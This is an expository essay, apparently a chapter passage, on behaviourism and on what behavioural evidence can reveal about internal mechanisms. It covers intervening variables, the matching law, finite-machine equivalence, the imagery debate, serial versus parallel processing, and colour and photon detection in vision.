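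So Skinner was right about the case he described, in which an experimenter can observe only $E$ and $B$ and can change $I$ only through $E$. He acknowledged that independent information about the inner state would be better for prediction, because it concerns the animal's present condition and makes its history unnecessary. In the example, someone who could measure thirst directly would expect 80 per cent of thirsty rats to drink and 10 per cent of the others, even without knowing when the animals had last had water. But Skinner thought such information was seldom, if ever, available, and he said there was no way to alter neural processes directly at the right moment.

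That was already becoming untrue. In 1953 the Swedish physiologist Bengt Andersson reported that goats started drinking when he injected a little concentrated salt solution into the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. He could not have predicted this effect from records of how long goats had gone without water. Skinner had anticipated discoveries of this kind. He wrote that they would increase control over behaviour, but that people would still mostly control behaviour from outside, and psychologists would still have to study how.

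This is a good answer about control, but Skinner also wanted to show that inner states do not explain behaviour. In a later passage, reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 6*, he wrote that an inner cause "is no explanation of behavior until it has itself been explained". By that standard, going without water would explain nothing either, since it too has causes. Skinner's reason for stopping at the environment was that an experimenter can act there, which matters to people who want control. But knowing that a lack of water reliably leads to drinking does little to explain why it leads to drinking rather than sneezing.

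Skinner accepted that organisms have internal mechanisms that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that the organism "cannot adequately be treated simply as a black box". He expected neuroscientists to find out how today's reward changes tomorrow's behaviour, but he thought psychologists could establish the relation between reward and behaviour first, and that neuroscientists' findings could not alter it. This is true for an intact animal, though it does not show which relations will survive damage.

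The internal causes of behaviour are irrelevant for some purposes. In *Methodological behaviorism, evolution, and game theory*, Sober (1985) finds behaviourist assumptions in evolutionary biology and argues that they are not what is wrong with its theories. Natural selection favours birds that flee from hawks, and whether a bird flees from fear or by reflex makes no difference to its survival.

### Hempel's dilemma

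By 1958 Hempel no longer believed that all psychological terms could be translated into terms for behaviour. That year he gave Skinner's reasoning a general form and called it the theoretician's dilemma. According to the argument, a theory doesn't need unobservable terms if their purpose is to connect observations with one another. If the terms do connect them, there must be a law that connects the observations directly, and scientists can use that law instead. If the terms don't, scientists have no use for them.

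The logician William Craig had proved a theorem that seems to support this. Any theory of a suitable formal kind can be replaced by one that uses only observational terms and has all the same observational consequences. But the replacement usually needs infinitely many axioms, and constructing it requires the original theory.

Hempel rejected the dilemma because he thought theories do more than allow deductions from one observation to another. His example was white phosphorus, which smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30 °C. Suppose a theory lists these properties without saying which are enough to identify the substance. Nobody can then deduce from a sample's smell and solubility that it will catch fire. But someone who finds several of the properties together has reason to think the sample is phosphorus, and so to keep it away from heat. The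 term "white phosphorus" is useful because one hidden fact is responsible for many observations. Skinner's chain leaves out this possibility because it has only one cause and one effect.

### Several causes and several effects

Neal Miller, a psychologist who had studied under Hull's influence at Yale, applied the same idea to thirst in a 1959 chapter. An experimenter can make rats thirsty by depriving them of water, feeding them dry food or injecting salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how much they drink, how fast they press a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine in the water it takes to stop them drinking. Without an intervening variable, the experimenter has to find nine relations, one for each pairing of a cause with an effect. If all three causes act through a single state of thirst, six relations are enough, three connecting the causes to thirst and three connecting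 thirst to its effects.

The saving makes the idea testable. Take the simplest case, in which effects add up and are proportional to their causes. Let $a_i$ be the amount by which one unit of cause $i$ raises thirst, and $c_j$ the amount by which one unit of thirst raises response $j$. The effect of cause $i$ on response $j$ is then

$$b_{ij} = a_i c_j.$$

Suppose that $a = (2, 1, 3)$ and $c = (5, 4, 2)$. The nine effects, in whatever units suit each measure, are:

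| Cause | Water drunk | Lever presses | Quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Dry food | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Salt injection | 15 | 12 | 6 |

An experimenter sees only the nine effects, but they have to fit together. Since $b_{11}b_{22} = a_1c_1a_2c_2$ and $b_{12}b_{21} = a_1c_2a_2c_1$, it follows that

$$b_{11}\,b_{22} = b_{12}\,b_{21}.$$

Here both products are 40, and the same rule holds for any two rows and any two columns. After measuring the first row and the first column, the experimenter can therefore predict the other four numbers. For example, dry food should raise lever pressing by $8 \times 5 / 10 = 4$. If it raises pressing by 7, a single state of this kind cannot cause all the effects. Skinner's chain cannot be tested this way because it has only one cause and one effect, which leaves nothing to predict.

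Real animals can fail the test. Miller and two colleagues had reported in 1950 that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats but worked less hard for food. Food deprivation makes rats both eat more and work harder. In a table for hunger, the deprivation row would therefore have two positive entries, and the brain-damage row would have one positive and one negative. The two products would then have opposite signs, which could not happen if a single quantity called hunger controlled both behaviours. Passing the test would have been weaker evidence, because it would have supported some common state without showing what it is made of or where it is.

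Sober has developed a related test that needs only one stimulus and two responses. Suppose a stimulus puts an animal into an inner state on half of trials, and each of two responses occurs with probability 0.8 when the state is present and 0.2 when it is absent. Each response then occurs half the time. If the stimulus produced them independently, both would occur on a quarter of the trials. With the shared state, both occur on 34 per cent, because $0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.34$. The test doesn't work if the stimulus always produces the state, and the experimenter must also rule out unnoticed differences between trials, such as a warmer room, that affect both responses.

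Sober also argues that an inner variable can make a theory simpler. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for food that a dominant rival had not seen, whether a barrier had blocked the rival's view or the rival had been absent when the food was put out. In one model, the animal has a single belief, about whether its rival saw the food, and the model needs two adjustable numbers. In another, the animal has a different belief for each kind of situation, and the model needs six. A statistical criterion devised by Hirotugu Akaike estimates how well a model will predict new data. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives the existing data, then subtracts one for each adjustable number. The six-number model therefore scores higher only if its logarithm is greater by more than four. Sober claims only that the data could favour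 the simpler model, even though it attributes more sophisticated beliefs to chimpanzees.

### The matching law

Behaviourists' experimental results supported their approach better than their arguments that internal causes were unnecessary. Skinner and his students found, for example, that an animal rewarded every time gives up sooner when the rewards stop than one rewarded only occasionally. Richard Herrnstein, a student of Skinner's, found the most impressive of the behaviourists' quantitative laws in 1961.

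Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys. Each key paid out food for the first peck after an unpredictable interval, and he varied the average intervals while keeping the total at about forty rewards an hour. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the numbers of rewards, the matching law is

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}.$$

His schedules give these predictions:

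| Average interval, first key | Average interval, second key | Rewards per hour | Predicted share of pecks on first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 3 min | 20 and 20 | 50% |
| 2.25 min | 4.5 min | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% |
| 1.8 min | 9 min | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% |
| 1.5 min | never | 40 and 0 | 100% |

The birds' actual shares fell close to these values. The result isn't trivial, because a pigeon that divided its pecks evenly would have collected nearly all the same food. But it depended on a delay that Herrnstein imposed, in which a bird that switched keys had to wait a second and a half before a peck could produce food. Without this delay, pigeons tend to switch back and forth and match less well.

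Later experiments often found choices somewhat less extreme than the law predicts. In 1974 William Baum proposed a version with two adjustable numbers, a sensitivity $s$ and a bias $k$ towards one key:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = k\left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{s}.$$

Sensitivities of around 0.8 are common. At that sensitivity and with no bias, a key that delivers rewards five times as often as the other would get 78 per cent of the pecks instead of 83. An experimenter who has measured a particular bird's sensitivity and bias can predict how it will divide its pecks between new schedules, and can shift the division by changing the rewards. The law does not explain how the bird produces this division, and several rules for deciding when to switch keys would produce roughly the same proportions.

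### Rats that learned too much

Other experiments were hard to reconcile with the laws of learning. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day, and a second group never did. A third group found none for ten days and then found it on the eleventh. These rats had made many wrong turns until then, but on the twelfth day they made about as few as the rats that had found food every day.

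Hull's later formula would have predicted a quite different result, because by the twelfth day the first group had completed eleven rewarded trials and the third group only one. With $i = 0.05$, their habit strengths should have been 0.72 and 0.11. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the maze without reward and had not used what it had learned until it had a reason to. Some behaviourists replied that getting out of the maze might itself be rewarding, and the unrewarded rats had improved a little. Hull eventually changed his theory so that the size of the reward affected how vigorously an animal performed instead of how strong its habit became.

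Skinner could have accepted the result more easily, because ten days in a maze are part of an animal's history whether or not it finds food there. An input-output law that includes unrewarded visits among its inputs can predict the sudden improvement. The experiment therefore refutes the assumption that animals learn only through reward, but not the black-box method. It also shows that similar behaviour can accompany different internal states, like the calculator's pending operation.

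In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that what an animal learns also depends on which events are paired. They gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at every lick. Some rats were then made ill with X-rays or a poison, and others got an electric shock to the feet. When they later tested the taste and the flash and click separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the flash and click. The shocked rats did the reverse. Garcia and colleagues also showed that rats could connect a taste with an illness that began many minutes later, although most learning experiments had suggested that delays of more than a few seconds greatly impaired learning.

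Gallistel lists among the assumptions of radical behaviourism that animals learn by a single general-purpose process. The taste experiments are hard to reconcile with that, because rats linked nausea with flavours much more readily than with noises. But Garcia and Koelling established this result entirely from inputs and outputs, and anyone who wants to predict rats' behaviour can add it to the laws. The laws don't explain why a rat's nervous system favours flavours in this way. The explanation probably involves evolution as well as the brain, since food makes wild rats sick far more often than noises do.

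### Lashley on serial order

Karl Lashley, who had worked with Watson, argued in 1951 that behaviourists had the wrong account of skilled sequences. On their account, each movement produces sensations that trigger the next, so speech or piano playing is a chain of reflexes. Lashley pointed out that a pianist's fingers may make sixteen strokes a second. That leaves about sixty milliseconds for each, which is too little time for a sensation to reach the brain and set off a reaction.

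Lashley also drew evidence from mistakes. A speaker who says "our queer old dean" instead of "our dear old queen" has used a sound from the last word two words early. The sensation of saying the last word can't have caused this, because the speaker hadn't said it yet. Typists make similar errors when they double the wrong letter in a word. Lashley concluded that something inside a person prepares several elements of a sequence together and puts them in order, and that some slips happen when the ordering goes wrong.

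The previous response is no longer the stimulus that matters. A defender of input-output laws can still say that the whole phrase depends on the speaker's past and present surroundings, but nobody has a list of those surroundings from which to calculate the phrase. Lashley was a neurophysiologist, but this part of his case rested on timings and slips, which a psychologist can record without examining the brain. Later psychologists used reaction times to study how people prepare such sequences.

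### Chomsky and MacCorquodale

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to explain speech with the concepts he had developed for rats and pigeons. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959, and much of his review concerned what Skinner's terms mean outside the laboratory. In a rat experiment, the stimulus might be a light that the experimenter switches on. Skinner said that a person who looks at a painting and responds "Dutch" is under the control of subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky replied that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. In each case Skinner would have to name a different controlling property, and could do so only after hearing the remark.

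Skinner had found the same circularity in explanations that cite thirst. An observer who infers the stimulus from the response cannot use it to predict that response, even if the observer calls the stimulus part of the environment.

Chomsky also argued that children could not acquire language in the way Skinner proposed. By four or five they can understand and produce sentences they have never heard, and adults did not teach them most of what they know through careful reward. He concluded that the explanation must include innate principles of grammar. This argument has held up less well than his first. Artificial neural networks with no built-in grammar now produce new grammatical sentences after training on text, so general learning can achieve more than Chomsky allowed. But the networks are trained on far more language than any child hears, and their success doesn't show that children learn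 in the same way.

MacCorquodale, who had helped to clarify Hull's vocabulary in 1948, defended Skinner in 1970. He said that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of behaviourist doctrines, some of which Skinner did not hold. Skinner's book offered the hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also apply to speech, and the lack of tests did not make it false. MacCorquodale thought that several variables act on any remark at once, including the listener, the speaker's recent history and the object being discussed. He also denied that complicated behaviour must have complicated internal causes, since simple laws can produce complicated results when many operate together.

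He was right that Chomsky had not refuted the hypothesis by experiment. But a list of possible influences doesn't predict whether the person will say "Dutch" or mention the wallpaper, and Skinner had no way to measure how strong each influence was in ordinary conversation. Herrnstein, by contrast, could measure the rewards for both keys before he predicted the pecks. Chomsky inferred grammar from sentences and people's judgements about them, not from the brain, so Crick could have said that Chomsky too was studying the black box from outside.

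### What psychology kept

Most psychologists stopped calling themselves behaviourists but kept much of the practice. They still use operational definitions, which specify a variable by the procedure for producing or measuring it. An experimenter will write that rats were "water-deprived for 23 hours" rather than "thirsty", because another laboratory can repeat the procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the requirement for such definitions as behaviourism's lasting mark on psychology.

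Taken literally, though, an operational definition makes thirst after deprivation and thirst after a salt injection two different things, because the procedures differ. Miller's question of whether both produce the same state would then make no sense. In 1955 Meehl and Lee Cronbach argued that a psychological test need not define what it measures. A questionnaire about anxiety is better treated as imperfect evidence of anxiety, which researchers can check against other evidence, such as a racing pulse or a refusal to enter a lift.

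Psychologists still score people by performance. A memory test counts the words a person recalls, regardless of how well they say they remembered them, and developers test AI systems in much the same way. Behaviour therapists treated phobias successfully by changing what patients did, without theories of hidden conflict. Many of their successors now also discuss patients' beliefs, but a therapist treating a fear of spiders may still measure progress by how close the patient will go to one.

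## What behaviour can reveal about internal structure

How much a box's inputs and outputs can reveal about its inside is partly a mathematical question. In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, answered it for finite machines, which have a limited number of internal states and work in separate steps. Each state has a fixed output, and the next state depends only on the current state and the input. Moore imagined an experimenter who can choose such a machine's inputs and observe its outputs but cannot look inside.

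### Two counters that no test can tell apart

Suppose one machine counts the 1s in its input modulo 2, going back to 0 at every second 1, and another counts them modulo 4. Each machine shows only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

| Input so far | State of the modulo-2 machine | State of the modulo-4 machine | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | even |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | odd |
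| 11 | 0 | 2 | even |
| 111 | 1 | 3 | odd |
| 1111 | 0 | 0 | even |

An input of 0 leaves both machines as they are. Since 4 is even, the remainder after dividing a count by 4 is odd exactly when the count is odd. The machines therefore give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, which makes them behaviourally equivalent. This is an extreme case of underdetermination, where the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. Usually a new experiment might still favour one theory, but no experiment that observes only inputs and outputs can distinguish these two machines.

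The difference can still matter when something breaks. Suppose each machine has one relay for each state, and the modulo-4 machine's relay for state 3 sticks, so the machine can never leave that state. It will handle the first three 1s correctly and then report "odd" forever. A stuck relay in the modulo-2 machine would cause a wrong answer by the second 1 at the latest.

An experimenter can recover the smallest machine that behaves like the box. Starting from a larger machine, the experimenter groups states that have the same output, which gives {0, 2} and {1, 3} for the modulo-4 machine, and then splits any group whose members go to different groups after the same input. Here an input of 1 takes 0 and 2 into the odd group and 1 and 3 into the even group, so neither group is split. Treating each group as one state gives the modulo-2 machine. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic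 Automata*, prove that this procedure always ends with the smallest machine, and that any other machine of that size with the same behaviour is identical except for the names of its states.

A box must have at least as many internal states as the smallest machine that behaves the same way. A box that correctly reports whether a count is odd or even needs at least two. But it may have more, and there is no reason to expect a brain to be the smallest machine that would behave as it does.

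Two machines can also behave identically without one being a more elaborate version of the other. Calude and colleagues give a pair for which no matching of one machine's states to the other's preserves all the transitions between states. Counters modulo 4 and modulo 6 are a simpler example. Both can report correctly whether the number of 1s they have received is odd or even, but the modulo-4 counter returns to its starting state after every four 1s and the modulo-6 counter after every six.

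### How many tests it takes

Finding the smallest machine also requires an upper limit on the number of states. Moore proved that without one, any finite experiment leaves other machines that fit the results so far but will behave differently later. A counter that has been right for a thousand 1s may have a state that it reaches only on the next 1. If there is a limit, and the experimenter can get the box from any state to any other, a finite experiment is enough, though it may have to be very long.

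A combination lock shows how hard it can be to infer internal structure from behaviour alone. Suppose the lock takes $n$ binary digits, opens if they are all correct, and otherwise resets without showing how close the attempt was. Finding the right combination can take up to $2^n$ trials. At one trial a second, a lock with 20 digits could take twelve days and a lock with 40 digits about 35,000 years. Until someone tries the correct combination, the lock behaves just like a dummy that never opens. Someone who took off the cover could read the combination from $n$ parts.

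The lock and the dummy are not behaviourally equivalent, because they respond differently to one sequence of digits, but the experimenter has no quick way to find it. This difficulty is more realistic for psychology than the one posed by the two counters. A person's behaviour might reveal some internal process only after an unusual combination of experiences, and nobody could try all the combinations.

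Moore found another obstacle, which affects even an experimenter who already knows how the machine works. His example was a machine with four states. Here the states are P, Q, R and S, and a lamp is lit only in state S:

| State | Lamp | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | off | S | R |
| Q | off | P | R |
| R | off | S | S |
| S | on | Q | Q |

The lamp is off, and the experimenter wants to know whether the machine is in P, Q or R. An input of 0 sends both P and R to S, and after that no test can show which of the two the machine started in. An input of 1 sends both P and Q to R, so those two starting states can no longer be told apart. Either input would answer part of the question, but it would also make it impossible to learn what the other input would have shown. Calude and colleagues mention that physicists have taken this as a simple model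 of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

If the experimenter had several identical machines in the same state, they could give one machine the input 0 and another the input 1, much as Ashby's psychologist takes a fresh rat.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists agreed that people have the experience of seeing in the mind's eye, but disagreed about the format of the information behind it. According to the picture theory, a mental image represents an object roughly as a photograph does, with an arrangement of points that corresponds to the object's shape. Opponents such as Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the mind stores abstract descriptions, or propositions, such as "the upright stroke is twice as long as the crossbar".

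Much of the evidence came from reaction times. In 1973 Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people letters tilted at various angles and asked whether each was a normal letter or its mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright. This looks like good evidence that they turn a picture of the letter in their minds until it is upright, and that larger turns take longer.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no experiment of this kind could decide the matter. A format predicts nothing until a theory also specifies what the mind does with it. Anderson divided that work into encoding $E$, which turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, transformation $T$, which changes one representation into another, and decoding $D$, which turns a representation into a response $R$:

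$$R = D(T(E(S))).$$

Now take a different format, and suppose that a function $f$ translates every representation in the old format into one in the new format. The translation must not lose anything, so there must also be a function $f^{-1}$ that translates back. Encoding in the new format is $E^* = f\cdot E$. Anderson then defined compensating processes, in which the operation on the right comes first:

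$$T^* = f\cdot T\cdot f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D\cdot f^{-1}.$$

$T^*$ translates a representation back into the old format, does what $T$ would have done, and translates the result into the new format. Putting the three processes together gives

$$D^*\cdot T^*\cdot E^* = D\cdot f^{-1}\cdot f\cdot T\cdot f^{-1}\cdot f\cdot E = D\cdot T\cdot E,$$

because each translation cancels the one before it. The theories give the same response to every stimulus. They also go through corresponding steps, so if each step takes the same time, they predict the same reaction times.

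In mental rotation, the old format is a grid of filled and empty squares, and $T$ turns the pattern on the grid by a small angle. The new format is a list of propositions. For the letter R, Anderson lists six line segments, their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each corner from a central point. Turning the letter changes only those directions, so $T^*$ can add a few degrees to each without translating the list back into a grid. If a letter is tilted by 120 degrees and each step corrects 10 degrees in 30 milliseconds, both theories predict that turning it upright will take 360 milliseconds.

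Anderson rightly argued that small steps are as much an added assumption in the picture theory as in the list theory. A single subtraction could set the letter upright in the list, and a computer can turn a grid by 120 degrees in one operation. Small steps may seem contrived for the list, while people find them natural for pictures because solid objects turn gradually, but a picture in the brain would not have to turn that way.

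Anderson concluded that, "barring decisive physiological data", nobody could establish whether mental images are pictures or propositions. He thought simplicity and efficiency might help show whether the mind has one format or several, but not what the formats are. He also doubted that the physiological evidence of the time helped. For example, the right half of the brain is better at some spatial tasks, but it might be storing propositions about space.

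Anderson's argument resembles Crick's up to this point, but he drew a different conclusion. He advised psychologists to look for a model that predicts human behaviour across many situations, without worrying whether an equivalent model exists. Experiments can still refute such a model, and any experiment that does so also refutes all its equivalents. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants predictions, but it would not have satisfied Crick, who wanted to know how the brain actually works.

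### What the proof leaves out

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of his objections is that the theorem assumes a reversible function between the states of rival theories, and often there isn't one. If one theory says that people remember a letter's exact tilt, and another says that they remember only that it leans to the right, no function can recover the tilt from "leans to the right". An experimenter can separate these theories by asking people to reproduce the tilt. Anderson had stated this condition himself, so the objection does not refute the theorem, but it limits the theorem to formats that preserve the same distinctions.

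Hayes-Roth also argued that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. For example, two telephone directories might list the same million people, one ordered by surname and the other by number. They contain the same information, and anyone can convert one into the other. But finding out who has a given number takes about twenty looks in the directory ordered by number, because the reader can keep halving the range, and may take a million in the one ordered by surname.

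Anderson's compensating processes could hide this difference only if the surname reader worked about 50,000 times faster, or the other reader deliberately wasted time. He accepted that his mimicking model might need faster operations, but replied that too little was known about the brain to rule them out. However, we can rule them out without decisive evidence about the format. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a theory that needs a million sequential steps in a second is not credible. Even limited knowledge of internal mechanisms can therefore make behavioural evidence much more informative.

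Hayes-Roth also pointed out that the theorem gives no reason to think the rival theories are equally credible. It shows how to construct a propositional model that agrees with any given picture model, but only by starting from the picture model. A theory that implied a result in advance has passed a test that a copy adjusted afterwards has not. Anderson replied to this kind of objection that every theory of imagery would need adjusting, and that this counts against a theory only if it makes the theory much more complicated than its rivals. For letter rotation, at least, the adjusted theory was about as simple as the original.

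### Mental images in the brain

Researchers have since collected physiological data, but these have not settled the debate. The primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, contains a distorted map of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places. In 1995 Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of the picture theory, and his colleagues scanned people who closed their eyes and imagined objects at different sizes. As the picture theory predicts, larger images produced activity further forward in this area, towards the part that responds to the edges of the visual field.

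Other evidence is less favourable. Some people blinded by damage to the primary visual cortex still describe vivid mental images. In 2021 Alfredo Spagna and colleagues combined the results of many brain-scanning studies and found that imagery reliably activated a region on the underside of the left temporal lobe, but not the early visual areas. In 2025 Shuai Chang and colleagues studied people with aphantasia, who report having no visual images at all. The researchers could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which striped pattern these people were trying to imagine, but that activity was not enough to give them the experience of an image.

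Even a perfect map would not show how the brain's processes use it. A computer can store a photograph in memory cells scattered across a chip, and a program that reads them in the right order will work as well as if the cells were arranged like the picture. The layout of cells in the cortex matters to thinking only if the processes that use the cells depend on it. Anderson had suggested that a grid on the surface of the brain would settle the matter, but his own argument about format and process applies to the grid too.

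The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* reports that most experts, like most other people, probably still accept some form of picture theory, but it calls Kosslyn's version "much disputed". Some philosophers and scientists reject the assumption, shared by both sides, that inner representations cause imagery.

### One at a time or all at once

Psychologists have made more progress on a similar question, whether the mind handles several items one at a time (serially) or all at once (in parallel). In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each extra memorised digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones serially, and for years many psychologists took a linear increase like this as the mark of a serial process.

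Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why it isn't. The simplest case uses processes whose durations follow an exponential distribution. Such a process, if it is still running, always has the same chance of finishing in the next instant, and a process with rate $v$ takes $1/v$ on average. Suppose two of them run in parallel, each with rate $v$. While both are running, one or the other is twice as likely to finish at any moment as either alone, so on average the wait for a finish is $1/(2v)$. The remaining process then needs another $1/v$. The mean total is

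$$\frac{1}{2v} + \frac{1}{v} = \frac{3}{2v}.$$

If $v$ is 10 per second, this comes to 50 + 100 = 150 milliseconds. A serial system that handles one item with rate $2v$ and then the other with rate $v$ also takes 150 milliseconds on average, and its times have the same distribution. If the serial system chooses at random which item to take first, the two systems also produce each finishing order equally often.

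Parallel systems can produce Sternberg's straight line too. Suppose all the items share a fixed capacity, and whenever one is done, the others divide up its share. The system then completes items at a constant overall rate, just as a serial system does. With a rate of 10 per second, the mean times in milliseconds are:

| Items | Serial | Parallel, sharing a fixed capacity | Parallel, each item at full speed |
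|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 183 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 208 |

Sternberg's result counted against the system in the last column, whose times level off, but not against the system that shares its capacity. Townsend therefore treats a rising straight line mainly as evidence that capacity is limited. A flat line is more informative, because an ordinary serial system can hardly handle four items in the time it needs for one. He complains that researchers kept reading straight lines as evidence of serial processing long after theorists had pointed out the mistake, sometimes because they thought the serial account was simpler.

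### Townsend and Nozawa's factorial design

In 1995 James Townsend and Georgie Nozawa published an experimental design that separates many serial and parallel models by behaviour alone. Anderson cited the serial-parallel question as another issue that psychologists could not decide, and his pessimism would apply here too if the models could always mimic each other.

A person watches for two dots and presses a key. The experimenter makes each dot either bright or dim, which gives four combinations. Dimming a dot slows down the process that detects it, and the design assumes that it does not affect the process for the other dot. The experimenter then asks whether the delay from dimming one dot depends on whether the other is dim. If $t$ is the mean response time and its subscripts give the left and right dots, the quantity to calculate is

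$$M = t_{\text{dim,dim}} - t_{\text{dim,bright}} - t_{\text{bright,dim}} + t_{\text{bright,bright}}.$$

Let the process for a bright dot have a rate of 10 per second, and the process for a dim dot a rate of 5. The mean times in milliseconds, leaving out the time needed to press the key, are then:

| Dots | Serial, both needed | Parallel, both needed | Parallel, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bright | 200 | 150 | 50 |
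| One dim | 300 | 233 | 67 |
| Both dim | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| $M$ | 0 | −17 | +17 |

In the serial system, the delays add up. When a parallel system has to wait for both dots, dimming one slows the response less if the other is already delaying it. When either dot is enough, a bright dot can make up for a dim one, so the full delay appears only if both are dim. Any constant time for pressing the key cancels out of $M$.

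The serial system with rates $2v$ and $v$ can now be distinguished from the parallel ones. To match them when both dots are bright, its first stage would need a rate of 20 per second. When one dot is dim, that rate would have to fall to 15, whichever dot the system was working on. The process for one dot would therefore have to slow down when the experimenter dimmed the other, which the design rules out.

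Townsend and Nozawa also applied the test to the whole spread of response times. Let $S(t)$ be the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded by time $t$, and combine the four conditions as before to get a curve $C(t)$. For the parallel system in which either dot is enough, the rates in the table give

$$C(t) = e^{-10t} - 2e^{-15t} + e^{-20t} = \left(e^{-5t} - e^{-10t}\right)^2.$$

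A square is never negative, so the curve stays at or above zero. The parallel system that needs both dots gives the same curve upside down. A serial system that needs both dots gives a curve that dips below zero and then rises above it by an equal area. A serial system that can stop after one dot gives a flat curve. The curve can also identify a system that pools the signals from both dots into one total, which gives a positive $M$ but a curve with a small dip at the start.

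All this assumes that dimming one dot affects only one process, which would be false if bright dots also make people more alert. The effects are also small, so they are hard to measure. If individual responses vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, a thousand trials in each of the four conditions would still leave a standard error of about 6 milliseconds in $M$. Townsend also warns that some more complicated networks can give the same signs as the simple ones, and that in psychology slight changes in circumstances often alter the result.

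He therefore recommends combining several methods. In one, used by Charles Eriksen and Terry Spencer in 1969 and later by others, people see five items either all together for 200 milliseconds or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. When the items appear together, a serial system has only about 40 milliseconds for each, so it should make many more mistakes, while a parallel system still has 200 milliseconds for each. The results favoured parallel processing. In another method, every item is a target and the experimenter varies how many there are. Extra targets shouldn't help a serial system, which needs to check only one, but they should make most parallel systems faster. Here, too, the evidence has mostly favoured parallel processing.

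### Three colour receptors

Some of the best inferences from behaviour to internal structure come from research on the eye. In 1802 Thomas Young suggested that the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell tested the idea by having people adjust mixtures of coloured light to match a sample. People with normal vision need three suitable primary lights to match every possible sample, and they sometimes have to add one of the three to the sample instead of the mixture.

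A light can contain any combination of a huge range of wavelengths, so something in the visual system must reduce it to three numbers. If $s(\lambda)$ is the amount of light at wavelength $\lambda$, and $r_i(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of receptor type $i$, the numbers are

$$c_i = \int s(\lambda)\,r_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

Lights that give the same three numbers look the same, even if they are physically quite different. A computer screen can therefore imitate the yellow of a lemon with only red and green light.

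Matching experiments alone could not determine the sensitivity of each receptor. Two lights that have the same $c_1$ and the same $c_2$ also have the same $c_1 + c_2$ and the same $c_1 - c_2$, and vice versa, so receptors that responded to the sum and the difference would produce the same matches. The conversion from one pair of values to the other is a very simple case of Anderson's function $f$. Nineteenth-century researchers narrowed down the possibilities by testing colour-blind people, assuming that most of them lack one of the three receptor types but are otherwise normal.

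In 1964 two groups of researchers shone fine beams of light through single cones, the cells that detect colour, from human and monkey retinas. They found three types, each of which absorbed a different wavelength best. In 1987 Denis Baylor, Brian Nunn and Julie Schnapf recorded electrical responses from individual monkey cones and found that the three types were most sensitive at about 430, 531 and 561 nanometres. The sensitivities they measured accounted well for human colour matches.

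Colour matching alone could not show that the eye has only three types of receptor, because an eye with four could combine their signals into three before they reached the brain. Some women do have four types of cone, because of a variant gene on one of their X chromosomes. When Gabriele Jordan and colleagues tested 24 such women in 2010, only one behaved as if she had a fourth colour signal. An investigator relying on colour matching would have counted three types of cone in the other 23.

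### A single photon

Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne (1942) reached an even more precise conclusion by asking people whether they could see faint flashes. Their observers sat in the dark until their eyes were fully adapted, then looked for blue-green flashes lasting a thousandth of a second. The researchers defined the threshold as the energy at which an observer saw the flash on 60 per cent of trials.

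In *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye of the Fly*, Reichardt relates that people's thresholds for seeing a flash were between 54 and 148 photons at the front of the eye. The eye reflects or absorbs much of this light, and some passes straight through the retina, so only about 5 to 14 photons acted on the rods, the receptors used in dim light. These photons fell at random on an area with about 500 rods. With 5 photons, the chance that any rod absorbs two of them is about 2 per cent, and with 14 it is about 17 per cent. Yet people saw the flash on 60 per cent of trials, so most of the time they must have been seeing it with rods that had each absorbed a single photon.

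The researchers had another line of evidence, which did not require an estimate of how much light the eye loses. The number of photons absorbed varies from flash to flash, following a Poisson distribution. If a person sees a flash whenever the rods absorb at least $k$ photons, and the average number absorbed is $a$, the probability of seeing it is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-a}a^{j}}{j!}.$$

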